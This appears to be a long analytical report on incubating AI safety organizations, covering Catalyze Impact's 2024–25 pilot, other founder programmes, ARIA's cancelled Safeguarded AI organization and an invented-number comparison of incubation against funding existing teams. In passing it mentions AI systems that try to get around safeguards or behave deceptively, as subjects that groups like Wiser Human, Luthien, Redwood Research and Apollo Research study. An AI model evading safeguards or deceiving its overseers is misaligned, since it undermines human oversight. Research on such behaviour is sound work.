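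Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, set aside $15,000 for Catalyze as a Manifund donor. Many MATS graduates wanted to found organizations, but most had never done so and knew few suitable partners. Kidd had reservations because Bos and one of her two colleagues had little experience of founding organizations, and nobody on the core team had much experience of grantmaking in AI safety. He also worried that there might not be enough senior researchers to lead several new organizations at once, and that the programme might help projects that made AI more powerful without making it safer. He disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and had co-founded the London office where it hoped to meet.

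### Eleven organizations in London

The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Catalyze Impact introduced 11 organizations at the end of it:

| Organization | Founders | Plan | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | 2 | Test whether AI systems can get around safeguards | $400,000 |
| Unnamed company | 1 | Build tools that automate AI safety research | $400,000 |
| TamperSec | 1 | Make a secure box that detects tampering with AI hardware | Up to $2 million |
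| Netholabs | 3 | Record the brains of mice in order to model them | Not stated |
| More Light | 1 | Protect people who expose wrongdoing at AI companies | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | 1 | Automate AI safety research with AI agents | $100,000 |
| Luthien | 1 | Turn research on AI control into working products | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | 1 | Develop research methods that adapt to each context | $100,000–500,000 |
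| Anchor Research | 1 | Test AI agents that run for days or weeks | $50,000–200,000 |
| Aintelope | 2 | Study cooperative behaviour by simulating brain-like mechanisms | 475,000 (currency not stated) |
| AI Leadership Collective | 2 | Train safety-minded staff at AI companies | $264,000–532,000 |

AI control, Luthien's subject, means methods that keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to get around them.

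Catalyze's organizations vary much more than those in a CE cohort. An expert in hardware security would struggle to compare TamperSec with Netholabs or More Light, and few donors could judge all three. Catalyze had planned to incubate only technical research organizations, but More Light and AI Leadership Collective do other kinds of work.

Some of the 11 were already under way. TamperSec's founder had worked on it full time since September 2024, with money or help from several other groups. Netholabs planned to open its third animal research facility, so it almost certainly hadn't started from scratch three months earlier. Catalyze acted as an accelerator for these two.

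Two of the solo founders, Jacques Thibodeau of the unnamed company and Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research, had come up with almost the same plan to automate safety research with AI agents. Catalyze presented their projects as separate organizations, one a company and the other probably a charity. By its next update, the two were working together as Coordinal Research, a non-profit. Mehta credited the programme's mentoring, networking and co-founder matching, and said he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without the programme.

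This is a success for matching, and a better result than two one-person groups competing for the same donors. The two founders had also tested their interest in the idea independently, before either had a reason to please the other. But an idea-first incubator would have avoided the duplication by listing the idea once. Coordinal had raised $110,000 by then, about a fifth of the $500,000 its two predecessors had sought in total.

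### The pilot against its own targets

Catalyze deserves credit for setting targets that outsiders can check:

| Target in the funding application | What is known |
|---|---|
| At least 8 researchers and 8 entrepreneurs take part | 16 founders named; no breakdown by type |
| 30% of organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | Highest reported total: nearly $190,000, within two months |
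| At least four papers at leading conferences within two years | Due by early 2027; none reported in the update |
| Three in five participants find a co-founder through the programme and still work together four months later | Possible for 11 of the 16 named founders; confirmed as a match for two |
| More than 80% would recommend the programme | Not reported |
| Participants make 20 useful contacts on average | Not reported |

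The fundraising target required four of the 11 organizations to raise more than $1 million. Catalyze named none that had in its update, published some months after the pilot and before the year was up. Of the three organizations it singled out, Luthien had raised the most, and it would have needed more than five times as much to pass $1 million. TamperSec or Netholabs might have raised more from investors, since hardware companies can raise large sums, but Catalyze did not say that either had. The target was ambitious to begin with, given that CE's charities typically start with less than $200,000. Catalyze also had far less money to run the programme than it had planned.

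Co-founder matching is harder to judge. At the end of the pilot, nine of the 16 named founders (56%) had a partner. The merger that created Coordinal raised this to 11 (69%). That would exceed the 60% target only if all the teams had met through Catalyze and stayed together, and if nobody had left the programme without founding anything. If Catalyze matched only Coordinal's founders, the figure falls to 13%.

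Seven of the 11 organizations had a solo founder, which is a weak result for a programme built around finding people a co-founder. Having only one founder may not have hurt them, though. Luthien, which had one founder, raised more than Wiser Human, which had two.

Aintelope hoped to publish two or three papers by the end of 2025, and several other organizations do research that could lead to papers. A target of four for the whole cohort looks reachable. But the number of papers is a poor test for TamperSec and irrelevant to a group that protects whistleblowers.

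At the end of the online phase, 66% of participants said that the time had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% said so at the end of the London phase. On average, they estimated that the programme had brought forward their progress as founders by about 11 months. These are generous ratings from people who had just finished a programme they enjoyed. A founder who is 11 months ahead would presumably have reached the same point without Catalyze, so taken at face value, the pilot mostly made things happen earlier. That could still be worth a lot if advanced AI arrives within a few years.

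Five of the original 11 can be traced into the months after the pilot. Luthien and Wiser Human continued under their own names, and Thibodeau's and Mehta's projects became Coordinal. Cecilia Callas of AI Leadership Collective described a communications project with seed funding, which sounds like a change from the fellowships she had planned. Within three months of the programme's end, Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, had enough funding for more than a year. It is unclear what became of the other six, or whether the five have lasted through 2026. None of the organizations that began in the pilot can count as durable before 2028.

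### Donors for the first year

Catalyze Impact set up two networks of funders, the first of which closely resembles CE's. The Seed Funding Circle is for donors who can give at least $15,000 a year to non-profits. The Investor Network is for people and firms that can invest at least $20,000 a year in companies. Members of either network can expect about two rounds a year, each taking 2 to 10 hours, and are not obliged to contribute. The circle considers three to six proposals per round, and Catalyze suggested that $50,000 to $300,000 could launch an organization.

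Funding three proposals at the bottom of that range would cost $150,000, the yearly minimum from ten donors. Funding six at the top would cost $1.8 million. For its three examples, Catalyze reported nearly $190,000 for Luthien, $110,000 for Coordinal and $15,000 for Wiser Human, about $315,000 in total. Wiser Human's amount equals one donor's yearly minimum and is less than 4% of what it had asked for.

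Donors in the circle can let independent AI safety experts decide for them. This makes sense because a donor with a few hours to spend on AI control, whole-brain recording or adaptive research methods is much less likely to spot a bad plan than a CE donor, who has a research report on each idea. However, the experts may well know the founders, because the field is small.

### Catalyze after the pilot

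Catalyze Impact tried to grow in autumn 2025 by advertising for one person to lead its programmes and another to find and select founders. Applications were due by 5 October, for a start around early November. Catalyze planned to run several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at a critical gap in the field.

Catalyze seems to have incubated few organizations since then. Its programme page, as saved by the Longterm Wiki in March 2026, gives a total of about 15, only about four more than the pilot's 11. Those four may have come from a later round, or they may include groups that Catalyze advised separately. It had already helped several young organizations before the pilot, including one it took through a week-long design sprint.

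If Catalyze does build each programme around a gap, it and CE will be moving towards each other's models, CE through its 2027 animal round. In both cases the programme would choose the problem and the founders would work out the solution.

### Thirty founders in a week

AI Safety Founders runs a community for people who want to start AI safety organizations. In late November 2026 it learned that it had funding for a programme it had not yet designed, and decided to launch it in San Francisco a week later. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes how the organizers did this.

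Recruitment was the hardest part, which Brinkmans had not expected. The organisers told everyone they knew and advertised widely, but two days later they had five sign-ups, three of them spam. They then emailed people they thought might suit the programme, which worked much better and also found the strongest candidates. By 2 December, the day before the start, they had designed a two-week course, arranged the opening event, accepted 30 people and turned away others they considered very good.

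Participants came to meet a co-founder and build something together, and the organizers did not choose which organizations they would found. With thirty participants, someone who worked with a different partner on each of ten working days would try only about a third of the others. CE gives fewer than half as many people five weeks to find partners and ideas. Two weeks is probably long enough to rule out a bad partner and start a promising conversation, but not to see how a pair handles a serious disagreement.

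In 2021, Leung and her colleagues thought that at most a few dozen people had experience in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. The organizers have since found 30 people in a week who were willing to spend a fortnight looking for a co-founder, which suggests that interest has grown, at least around San Francisco. It doesn't show that these people have that combination of experience. The organizer described them as "absolute top-quality" before they had begun the programme.

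AI Safety Founders had tried shorter formats before. About 50 people went to a matching evening, where the hosts grouped them by the problem they worked on (AI Safety Founders). At the smaller *AI Startup Sprint*, which was closer to the idea-first method, teams received a topic in AI safety, such as evaluation or governance, and had under an hour to turn it into a business pitch. This resembles one of the better-performing groups in Boss and colleagues' experiment, who chose their teammates but not their topic. But 17 people attended, and an hour is far too short to tell whether the approach works.

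### Bring your own partner, or your own plan

BlueDot Impact, which is best known for its AI safety courses, asks people to apply with a friend or colleague as a potential co-founder, but they don't need a polished idea. *Incubator Week* describes a five-day programme in San Francisco for people who already work in or near AI safety, biosecurity or a related field. During the week, pairs work out what could go wrong in the world, design a response, talk to experts and then pitch. BlueDot can give a successful pair up to $200,000 within two weeks.

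Requiring founders to bring their own partner spares them a hurried search among strangers, and two people who have already worked together know things about each other that no exercise will reveal. But it excludes anyone without such a partner. The pair also choose their own idea, and in the student experiment, choosing both partner and idea brought no benefit. BlueDot's experts may provide some of the criticism that two like-minded friends would not.

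Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses more than 25 AI safety organizations, takes founders at a later stage. Its Founders Residency will host three to six teams from 11 January to 2 July 2027. Constellation requires a plan that founders have tested with people who know the area, and tells anyone still exploring to look elsewhere. It publishes example projects but expects most strong applicants to propose something else. The residency is therefore an accelerator for most of its residents, many of whom will already have some funding and the beginnings of a team.

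Constellation gives residents desks for up to four people, an adviser, help with hiring and introductions to funders. It gives them no money and takes no stake. It has no curriculum because it relies on founders learning from working near other people in the field. Office space did little for companies at Start-Up Chile, but Constellation also offers regular advice and has many potential colleagues and critics in the same building.

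Founders who want only money can apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened in 2026 to replace its Long-Term Future Fund. Anyone can apply at any time. The older fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000. The new one expects most of its grants to be below $150,000, and thinks that whether a pilot happens often depends on getting a first $25,000.

EA Funds also gives a reason for not supplying ideas. It argues that starting from a funder's view of what should exist works well for ideas somebody has already noticed, but that open applications turn up projects nobody thought to ask for. This is a fair objection to relying on lists alone, since every idea on Coefficient Giving's list had to occur to a grantmaker first. But the two approaches can easily coexist, and Tailwind attempts both by inviting people to pitch something better. EA Funds' seed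 grant of about $1 million would cover fewer than seven grants of $150,000, so its open approach is small in scale for now.

### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Who brings the idea | Money for founders | Other help | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, active grantmaking | Funder; founder reshapes it | Grants | Headhunting | Several unnamed successes |
| Project Tailwind | Funder's list, or founder | Grants of $200,000 to over $200 million | Pitch days, workshops | None yet |
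| Halcyon Futures | Leaders it selects; some preferred topics | Grants and investments | Career advice, incubation | Over 20 organizations and companies |
| Fifty Years, 5050 | Five requests, or founder | Possible investment | 13-week course | 78 companies in all fields |
| Catalyze Impact | Founders | $50,000–300,000 suggested, from outside donors | Matching, mentors | 11 organizations in the pilot |
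| AI Safety Founders, sprint | Founders | None announced | Two weeks of matching | 30 participants |
| BlueDot Impact | Founders | Grants of up to $200,000 | Five days with experts | None reported |
| Constellation | Founders | None directly | Six months of space and advice | Starts in January 2027 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Founders | Grants, mostly under $150,000 | Introductions | New in 2026 |

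The programmes themselves reported the results in the last column. Three other programmes have even less evidence of results. Seldon Lab, the venture capital partner of AI Safety Founders, has no documented results. The incubator at Talos Network was still moving from a pilot to a full programme in 2026. Entrepreneur First runs a defensive technology programme called def/acc, and two of its interns also organized a hackathon to find technical people who might found AI safety companies. The interns called the hackathon a big success in *Hacking away at p(doom)*, but neither the hackathon nor def/acc has a record of companies launched and still running.

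Adding up the programmes' claims would count some organizations several times. TamperSec, which has one founder, credits Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, def/acc and Catalyze as backers. All four may have helped, but if each reported TamperSec as a success, the total would count it four times. The problem is likely to grow, because Constellation lets its residents take part in other programmes at the same time and mentions Tailwind as an example.

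## Can an incubator specify an organization when the research problem is poorly understood?

An incubator can specify most of an AI safety training programme and somewhat less of a company that tests or secures AI systems. For a new research agenda, it can specify the goals, budget, legal form and security rules, but very little of the research. Charity Entrepreneurship's (CE's) method requires an intervention that somebody has already tested, an outcome the founders can measure, and a plan that a capable newcomer can carry out, and gaps in AI safety rarely meet all three conditions.

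Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) gives founders its research report on an idea, along with notes on implementation, a reading list and a list of contacts. This spares them many decisions, and CE thinks a few wrong ones can ruin a charity.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when this help is useful. Suppose an organization succeeds only if ten decisions are all right, and the founders get each one right 90% of the time. They succeed about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If researchers have already settled six of the decisions correctly, the founders' chance rises to about 66% (0.9⁴). But if the researchers are right only 80% of the time on each of those six, the chance falls to about 17% (0.8⁶ × 0.9⁴), which is lower than if the founders had made all ten decisions themselves.

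Specifying an organization helps only when the incubator's researchers know more about the question than the founders would. A good researcher can read the trials on iron fortification and will probably know more than the founders, but the people who know most about a question in alignment research are usually already working on it.

How much an incubator can specify also depends on the kind of organization. BlueDot put technical people, policy people and generalists through one incubator and found that the mix made it harder to cover execution in depth. It planned separate tracks for policy, research and commercial ventures.

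### A training programme

Training programmes are the easiest of these gaps to specify, because a founder can copy the format of an existing one. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project thought there were plenty of easy opportunities for an incubator of medium-sized talent programmes. Ben Clifford, one of its founders, added that community building doesn't require deep expertise in AI or biosecurity.

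The outcome is harder to specify. In November 2025 Ryan Kidd of MATS, the research training programme, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too little status to people who start organizations. Commenters soon argued over whether MATS itself was getting better or worse. Kidd said its standards had risen with every cohort, citing an acceptance rate that had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 and improvements in mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores. A critic replied that the typical participant had become weaker, and that by the end half couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who had attended two cohorts thought that quality had slipped slightly but that most participants were very concerned about the risk.

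If well-informed people can't agree on whether the field's best-known programme is improving, an incubator can hardly tell a new founder which metric to improve. A programme can even have the opposite of its intended effect. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* had helped to recruit safety researchers through workshops between 2018 and 2020. The participant they most clearly influenced was persuaded to work on AI safety, but a few months later took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

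A newcomer can run most of a training programme, but needs help judging people. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a course for which 298 people signed up and about 15 took part. The organizer had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and expected technical colleagues to write it, but useful feedback had to come from someone who understood what alignment research needs, communicated well and had several free hours a day. An incubator could solve this by finding an experienced partner, much as Fortify Health's founders hired people who knew India.

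### An evaluation or security service

A company that tests AI models or protects them from theft has customers, so its founders learn fairly quickly whether anyone wants the product. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares the business opportunity in AI safety to cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, which helps businesses grow online because their partners trust the systems. For such a company, an incubator can name the product, as Fifty Years does in its requests for start-ups, and identify likely buyers.

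Sales show what buyers want, though, which may have little to do with catastrophic risk. An AI company might prefer a test its model will pass to one that finds a serious problem. One commenter on Kidd's post warned that founders who look for ideas venture capitalists will fund may end up with ideas that sound good but do nothing for safety. Non-profits, by contrast, get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and local prestige, according to another commenter, and all of these can mislead them about what helps.

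It is also hard to tell whether a gap exists. Snodin and his team at Rethink Priorities found that an area that had looked neglected was in fact crowded. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought incubators make this problem worse. The commenter argued that there is little need for a fifth evaluation company, because people who want to do standard evaluations can join METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The commenter saw more value in new kinds of tests, such as Andon Labs' test of whether an AI system can run a vending machine business. Published lists of gaps are prone to this problem because an idea that is easy to describe in a paragraph has probably occurred to several people already.

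AISafety.com, an earlier alignment start-up, needed several things to go right at once. Its founder received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund after estimating a 60% chance of failure. According to *Retrospective*, the founder gave up after 18 months, when the main customer was not going to commit, Microsoft's products made the business look uncompetitive, and the data were unpromising for alignment research. An incubator could have investigated the customer and the competition in advance, but it would have struggled to predict whether the data would be useful for alignment research.

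### A new research agenda

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, made the most detailed public attempt to specify an AI safety research organization. ARIA's programme aimed to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. In June 2025, ARIA offered £18 million to a single non-profit that would do the machine learning research the programme needed, and welcomed new founding teams.

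ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), specified much about the organization. It had to be based in Britain, with world-class security and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity. It could not be a company or sit directly inside a university. Founders had to bring promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA also set four technical objectives and the dates on which other teams would hand over their work.

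But ARIA left the research directions to the applicants and encouraged them to list many, expecting them to drop most of these. Applicants also had to propose their own measures of progress. They had up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organizational ones, such as how to choose the board. Even with expert staff and a large budget, ARIA could specify much more about the organization than about its researchers' daily work.

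ARIA had also paid prospective founders to help specify the organization. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, up to five teams received money to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. CE, by contrast, specifies an organization before recruiting its founders.

A newcomer would find it very hard to lead such an organization. One commenter on Kidd's post thought that most attempts to found groups in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, "seem doomed". Founders in this field have to keep judging which research is best, with no mentor to defer to and often no clear sign when they are wrong. The commenter was happy for newcomers to join as partners, but struggled to think of a successful AI safety organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone else asked whether Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour,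 might be an exception.

| | Training programme | Evaluation or security service | New research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has anyone tested it?** | Yes, several programmes exist | Partly; similar products exist | No |
| **What can founders measure?** | Placements, but not whether the work helps | Sales, but not whether risk falls | Little for years, and experts disagree about what counts |
| **Can a newcomer run it?** | Mostly, with help in judging people | With a technical co-founder | Only as a junior partner |
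| **What can an incubator specify?** | Format, budget, partners | Product, likely buyers | Goals, budget, legal form, security |

Some research agendas need an existing group willing to pursue them more than they need a founder. Snodin thought this was typical of work on AI risk, and a reader agreed because a larger think tank already has the money, staff and reputation that a small new team would have to build.

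### When the best idea depends on the founder

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project asked experts in several fields which organizations most needed to exist. None of the ideas stood out, and most of the experts thought the best idea depended on who was available to carry it out. The team concluded that almost no idea is good "in a vacuum". When a reader asked Snodin how many good AI projects were left, he similarly thought there were lots, provided each had a well-suited team, which might be a high bar.

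Invented numbers make the difficulty clearer. Here each figure is the good a project would do, and a negative figure means harm:

| Idea | Led by an expert | Led by a capable newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Health programme A | 10 | 8 |
| Health programme B | 6 | 5 |
| AI safety course | 6 | 5 |
| New research agenda | 20 | −4 |

Programme A does more good than programme B whoever leads it, so a health incubator can safely choose A before it recruits anyone. In AI safety, the research agenda is the best choice for an expert and the worst for a newcomer. If one founder in four is an expert, the course does an average of 5.25 units of good and the agenda only 2. An incubator that waits to see who applies, and gives the agenda only to experts, averages 8.75 units. If it chose the idea first, it would therefore lose at least 3.5 units, or 40% of the good it could have done.

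A weighted factor model can't easily handle this, because it gives each idea one total score before anyone knows who the founder will be. CE's version accounts for scarce talent, but only by lowering the agenda's score, which doesn't show that the agenda is excellent for one applicant and harmful for another.

Rethink Priorities' scoring also suffered because the scorers knew little about the projects. Snodin told a reader that a deep understanding of a project and its field seemed very important for working out what to do, if anything, and what sort of founder the project needed. He thought another promising approach was to build up knowledge and contacts in one area, such as American AI policy, before looking at specific ideas. More research would fix the scorers' lack of knowledge, but it wouldn't produce a ranking that holds for every founder. His team's experience can't show which of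 these two problems did more damage.

The evidence that ideas and people are inseparable is not very strong. It is a general impression from experts, and the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project didn't report how many of them held it. The project's matchmaking pilot points slightly the other way, because it found promising candidates for every idea. However, a patron assessed the candidates for only one idea, so the candidates for the other ideas may have looked better than they were.

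The problem also arises outside AI safety, as CE's specialist track shows. Ideas that depend so much on the founder are exceptions in health but probably the norm in AI safety research.

### Could an unprepared founder do harm?

If a newcomer's research agenda achieved nothing when it failed, instead of doing harm, the negative number in the table would become zero and the agenda's average would rise from 2 to 5, almost level with the course. How cautious an incubator should be therefore depends largely on how often failed projects do harm.

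The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project thought this danger was serious. An investor in an ordinary start-up can lose only the investment, but a project on existential risk could do at least as much harm as the good it was meant to do. The team worried that incubators would encourage people to attempt ambitious projects they couldn't carry out, or to work on ideas they didn't understand. It also feared "poisoning the well", where one bad attempt discourages later efforts in the same area. A clumsy approach to a government, for example, could make officials reluctant to meet the next group.

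An1lam, a reader who had discussed the matter with another blogger, called this concern "real but overblown". An1lam suspected that it was being used to justify refusing any idea that might do harm. An1lam thought funders should back ideas whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms, or at least make sure that this is true of their grants as a whole. An1lam had also objected that the project asked founders for too much experience. Besides GiveWell's founders, An1lam cited Nick Bostrom, who apparently had not founded an organization before the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

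These examples are only a partial answer to the argument. Bostrom was new to running an institute, but he had already written about existential risk for years. GiveWell's founders are a better example, since they came from finance and knew little about charity. But a new charity evaluator can correct mistaken recommendations, while some mistakes in biosecurity or AI policy might be much harder to undo.

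Another reader, who had earlier warned about accidental harm, mostly agreed with An1lam. This reader cared less about preventing all damage than about being able to close a project that turned out badly, except where the damage would be very large from the start. On this view, an incubator can reduce the danger because some people would otherwise go ahead with their own money, and founders who receive money and advice are more likely to listen when their backers tell them to stop. The project's founders similarly wrote that they worried most about people who fund themselves or have less established funders.

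Jade Leung replied that the fear of being too cautious had been one of her reasons for starting the project. She still worried more that founders would think too little about harm than too much, but she didn't want them to avoid every risky idea. She would support a risky project if its expected value remained high and the founder had found reasonable ways to limit the danger, and she thought most funders in the movement would too.

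Another reply used the example of Dropbox. When the company started, nobody was an expert in storing files online, so its founders could become the experts by building the product. A founder in AI or biology can't learn the field that way, and trying to may harm other people.

By the end, An1lam thought that they mostly agreed, though still not quite on the danger of harm. Neither An1lam nor Leung named a project that had done harm, and both said that the question was hard to discuss in the abstract. The workshop participant who went to OpenAI is one possible example, but only one, and the staff of that programme knew the field well.

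With so little evidence, a general rule against newcomers is hard to defend. Extra caution makes most sense for projects that approach governments, handle dangerous information or develop more capable AI. A testing product that fails to sell is less of a concern for an incubator.

### What could replace a fixed plan

The founders of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project favoured specialist foundries as the remedy. Joey Savoie of Charity Entrepreneurship gave similar advice. He said that almost everyone who contacted him about starting an incubator wanted to cover too much, and that he first asked them how many successful projects they had founded.

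A specialist foundry should make better advance decisions, but nobody seems to have tested a strictly specialized one in AI safety. Rethink Priorities' team didn't narrow its work to AI until a couple of months in, and Snodin thought the team knew less about AI than about some other risks. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Austin Chen describes Surplus, his new incubator for software projects in effective altruism and AI safety. Surplus specializes in a type of product, which may help with building products but less with deciding which ones would reduce risk.

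The matchmaking pilot tried using expert patrons, and it stalled on all but one of its ideas. Patrons can supply the knowledge that a generalist team lacks, but they are busy and can lose interest. They also can't completely replace the incubator's judgement because, as the project's founders pointed out, only the incubator's staff can see how an idea fits the people who apply to work on it.

Rethink Priorities never got to test its founder-in-residence scheme. Manifund's proposal, *Founder In Residence*, is closer to a foundry, in that it would give a talented person one of Manifund's own ideas to work on in house and later spin out. The proposal cites The Curve, a conference about AI, as an earlier success of this approach. That is encouraging for events, where the organizers soon find out whether people came and enjoyed themselves, but researchers rarely get feedback that quickly.

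The most direct solution is to find an outstanding person first, then write a proposal to suit them. Snodin listed this among the approaches his team hadn't tried. Coefficient Giving's active grantmaking comes close, since its staff choose a gap but let the project change to fit the founder. Ambitious Impact is moving slightly in the same direction with its specialist track. But the more a proposal depends on one person, the less useful it is if that person says no.

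Funders have often preferred short grants with frequent checks. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project reported that funders would sometimes take bigger risks if the founders understood the dangers, had trusted advisers and tried risky steps in small, temporary ways. An incubator could easily apply these conditions to almost any project.

ARIA now uses a version of this for security software. Under its new call, teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each finished system. This suits software that can be tested at the end of each cycle, although the call has no published results yet. A new research agenda may have nothing to show after eight weeks, or even after a year, so a check at either point would mostly reward founders who present their plans well. Short grants also deter people who would have to leave good jobs, and these are often the experts a research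 organization needs.

### How quickly an idea report goes out of date

ARIA opened the call for its research organization on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October, and called off the search around that deadline. The specification therefore lasted about three months. The reasoning behind it dated from early 2024.

David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the new organization was supposed to develop would soon emerge without it, and that ARIA would probably have funded none of the applicants. When a colleague suggested stopping at once, he quickly agreed.

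Ammann gives the same explanation in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis of May 2026, and says that the £18 million went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. To illustrate the pace of change, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of biology software without help, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The programme had also assumed that countries might agree to release powerful AI only through a system of verified safeguards, but by then such an agreement had become less likely.

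ARIA had anticipated part of the problem by asking applicants to predict how their measures of progress would change because of their own work and because of general improvements in AI. This is a good question for any AI safety idea, since a gap that will soon close without help doesn't justify founding an organization. But ARIA's own answer was still a forecast, and nobody has shown that ordinary AI progress has supplied everything the cancelled organization would have produced.

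CE's usual timetable would be too slow for an idea like this. Its autumn 2025 charities launched almost nine months after applications closed, and the research was done even earlier. In health, a delay that long does little damage. AIM could offer its salt idea to five cohorts in a row because salt's effect on blood pressure and the number of people who eat too much salt change little from year to year.

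The AI safety ideas most likely to become outdated quickly are plans to build something that the next AI models may do by themselves. One example is Coordinal Research's plan to automate safety research, which came out of Catalyze's pilot in 2025. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that automated researchers had significantly reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. The three did this work in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Anyone taking up Coordinal's original idea today would have to offer something that AI companies are unlikely to build for themselves.

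Other ideas may become more valuable as AI improves. Dalrymple expects this of ARIA's proof tools because better models will be able to do more with them. An incubator could sort its own list this way and note which AI advance would make each idea unnecessary. It could then check for that advance before recruiting founders and again before making the seed grant. ARIA stopped before choosing anyone, so its applicants lost only the time spent on their proposals, but founders who had already left their jobs would lose much more.

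## When is a new organization better than money for an existing one?

A new organization is usually the better choice only if existing ones would do the work badly or would have done much of it without the extra money, because an established team is easier to find and more likely to survive. In 2023, when money for AI risk projects was tight, few new projects had a good enough case for funding. By late 2026, the field's largest funder had more money than its staff could place. This makes incubation worth trying more often, but doesn't make it better than expanding a good team.

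### Four ways to fill a gap

Coefficient Giving wants dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies. A funder could incubate an organization to produce the scorecard, place the project in an existing organization, pay a team that does similar work to expand, or wait for founders who already plan to produce one.

A scorecard of AI companies is a good project for a new organization. Existing groups that test AI models may rely on those companies for access or fees, so readers might not trust their grades. A new group has no such relationships to protect, and its founders can give the scorecard their full attention.

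The difficulty is finding those founders. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a commenter who had done some incubator work argued that people usually achieve more by starting one organization than by persuading others to start two, because a vision is hard to convey and most people talented enough to carry it out are already doing something as good. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving reports better experiences, saying that much of its headhunting success came from people outside its immediate networks who went on to build large organizations. Neither gives figures.

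An existing organization already has staff, a reputation and infrastructure such as payroll and legal advice. Coefficient Giving tells prospective founders that advantages like these, or access to scarce resources, make an existing organization a better fit for some projects. It recommends talking to people who already work on the problem, and will consider proposals for a new team inside their organization. One of its grantmakers also worked closely with an existing group, Heron AI Security, on a shortlist of pressing problems in information security, and Heron now has new programmes to address them.

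A host has its own priorities, though. If its budget shrinks, it may move its best people off the project, and the project's leader can't do much about it.

When funders pay an existing team to expand, they can judge it by its past work. In 2026, Coefficient Giving staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be deceptive. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. A funder knows far more about teams like these than about two founders who met a month ago. But a team that expands will often do more of what it already does, which may leave the gap open.

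Waiting for founders to apply requires almost nothing of the funder, and those who apply with a plan presumably believe in it. But such founders may never apply. Coefficient Giving received few promising applications for most of the gaps it had identified, and it closed an open call to give its staff more time to search for founders.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The project costs $3 million over three years, and the funder spends that money only if it finds someone to run the project. If the project lasts three years, it does 100 units of good, and otherwise it does none.

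| | Incubate | Host | Expand | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and search | $400,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance of finding founders or a team | 50% | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of then lasting three years | 65% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Share that would have happened anyway | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| **Expected spending** | **$1.9 million** | **$2.0 million** | **$2.75 million** | **$0.35 million** |
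| **Expected extra good** | **26** | **33.6** | **48.6** | **3.3** |
| **Extra good per $1 million** | **13.7** | **16.8** | **17.7** | **9.3** |

For incubation, the expected extra good is 100 × 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.8 = 26 units. The expected spending is $400,000 for the search plus half of $3 million.

In this example, expanding the existing organization gives the better result, and the incubator would struggle to beat it by improving its own work. Finding founders every time would raise the incubator's result only to 15.3, because each extra launch also costs $3 million. Halving the cost of the search would also raise it to 15.3. The hypothetical search is expensive, at $800,000 per launch, but incubation would reach only 15.8 even at Charity Entrepreneurship's (CE's) highest estimated cost of £220,000 per launch. To overtake expansion through better survival alone, the incubator would need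 84% of its organizations to last three years, which is close to the most favourable reading of CE's record.

The ranking reverses most easily if existing organizations would have done a larger share of the work anyway. Raising this share by 20 points from the table's values, to 50% for the host and 60% for the expanding team, lowers their results to 12.0 and 11.8. Incubation then ranks first, although its own result is unchanged.

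This share is also very hard to estimate. A large organization with several donors might well have paid for the project from other funds, but it has little reason to tell a funder so. A funder could ask to see the organization's plans and budget without the grant.

The reversal is fragile because the example ignores what the founders would otherwise have done. If each founding team would have done 10 units of good in other jobs, incubation drops to 11.1 and again falls behind hosting and expansion. But the example also assumes that every option does the job equally well, which overstates the value of expansion if the project would be only one of a large team's many priorities.

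Whether a funder should incubate depends on how much money is available. When money is tight, the funder may have to turn down other projects that would do 15 units of good per $1 million, and it should choose those over an incubator that does 13.7. When money is plentiful, the best project it would have to turn down might do only 8, so it can expand the good teams and still have a reason to incubate.

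### More money than in 2023

In 2023, tight funding and funders' doubts about incubation helped persuade Rethink Priorities to stop looking for outside founders. Funders have much more to give now. The *AI safety funder bulletin* has these figures for nine of them:

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
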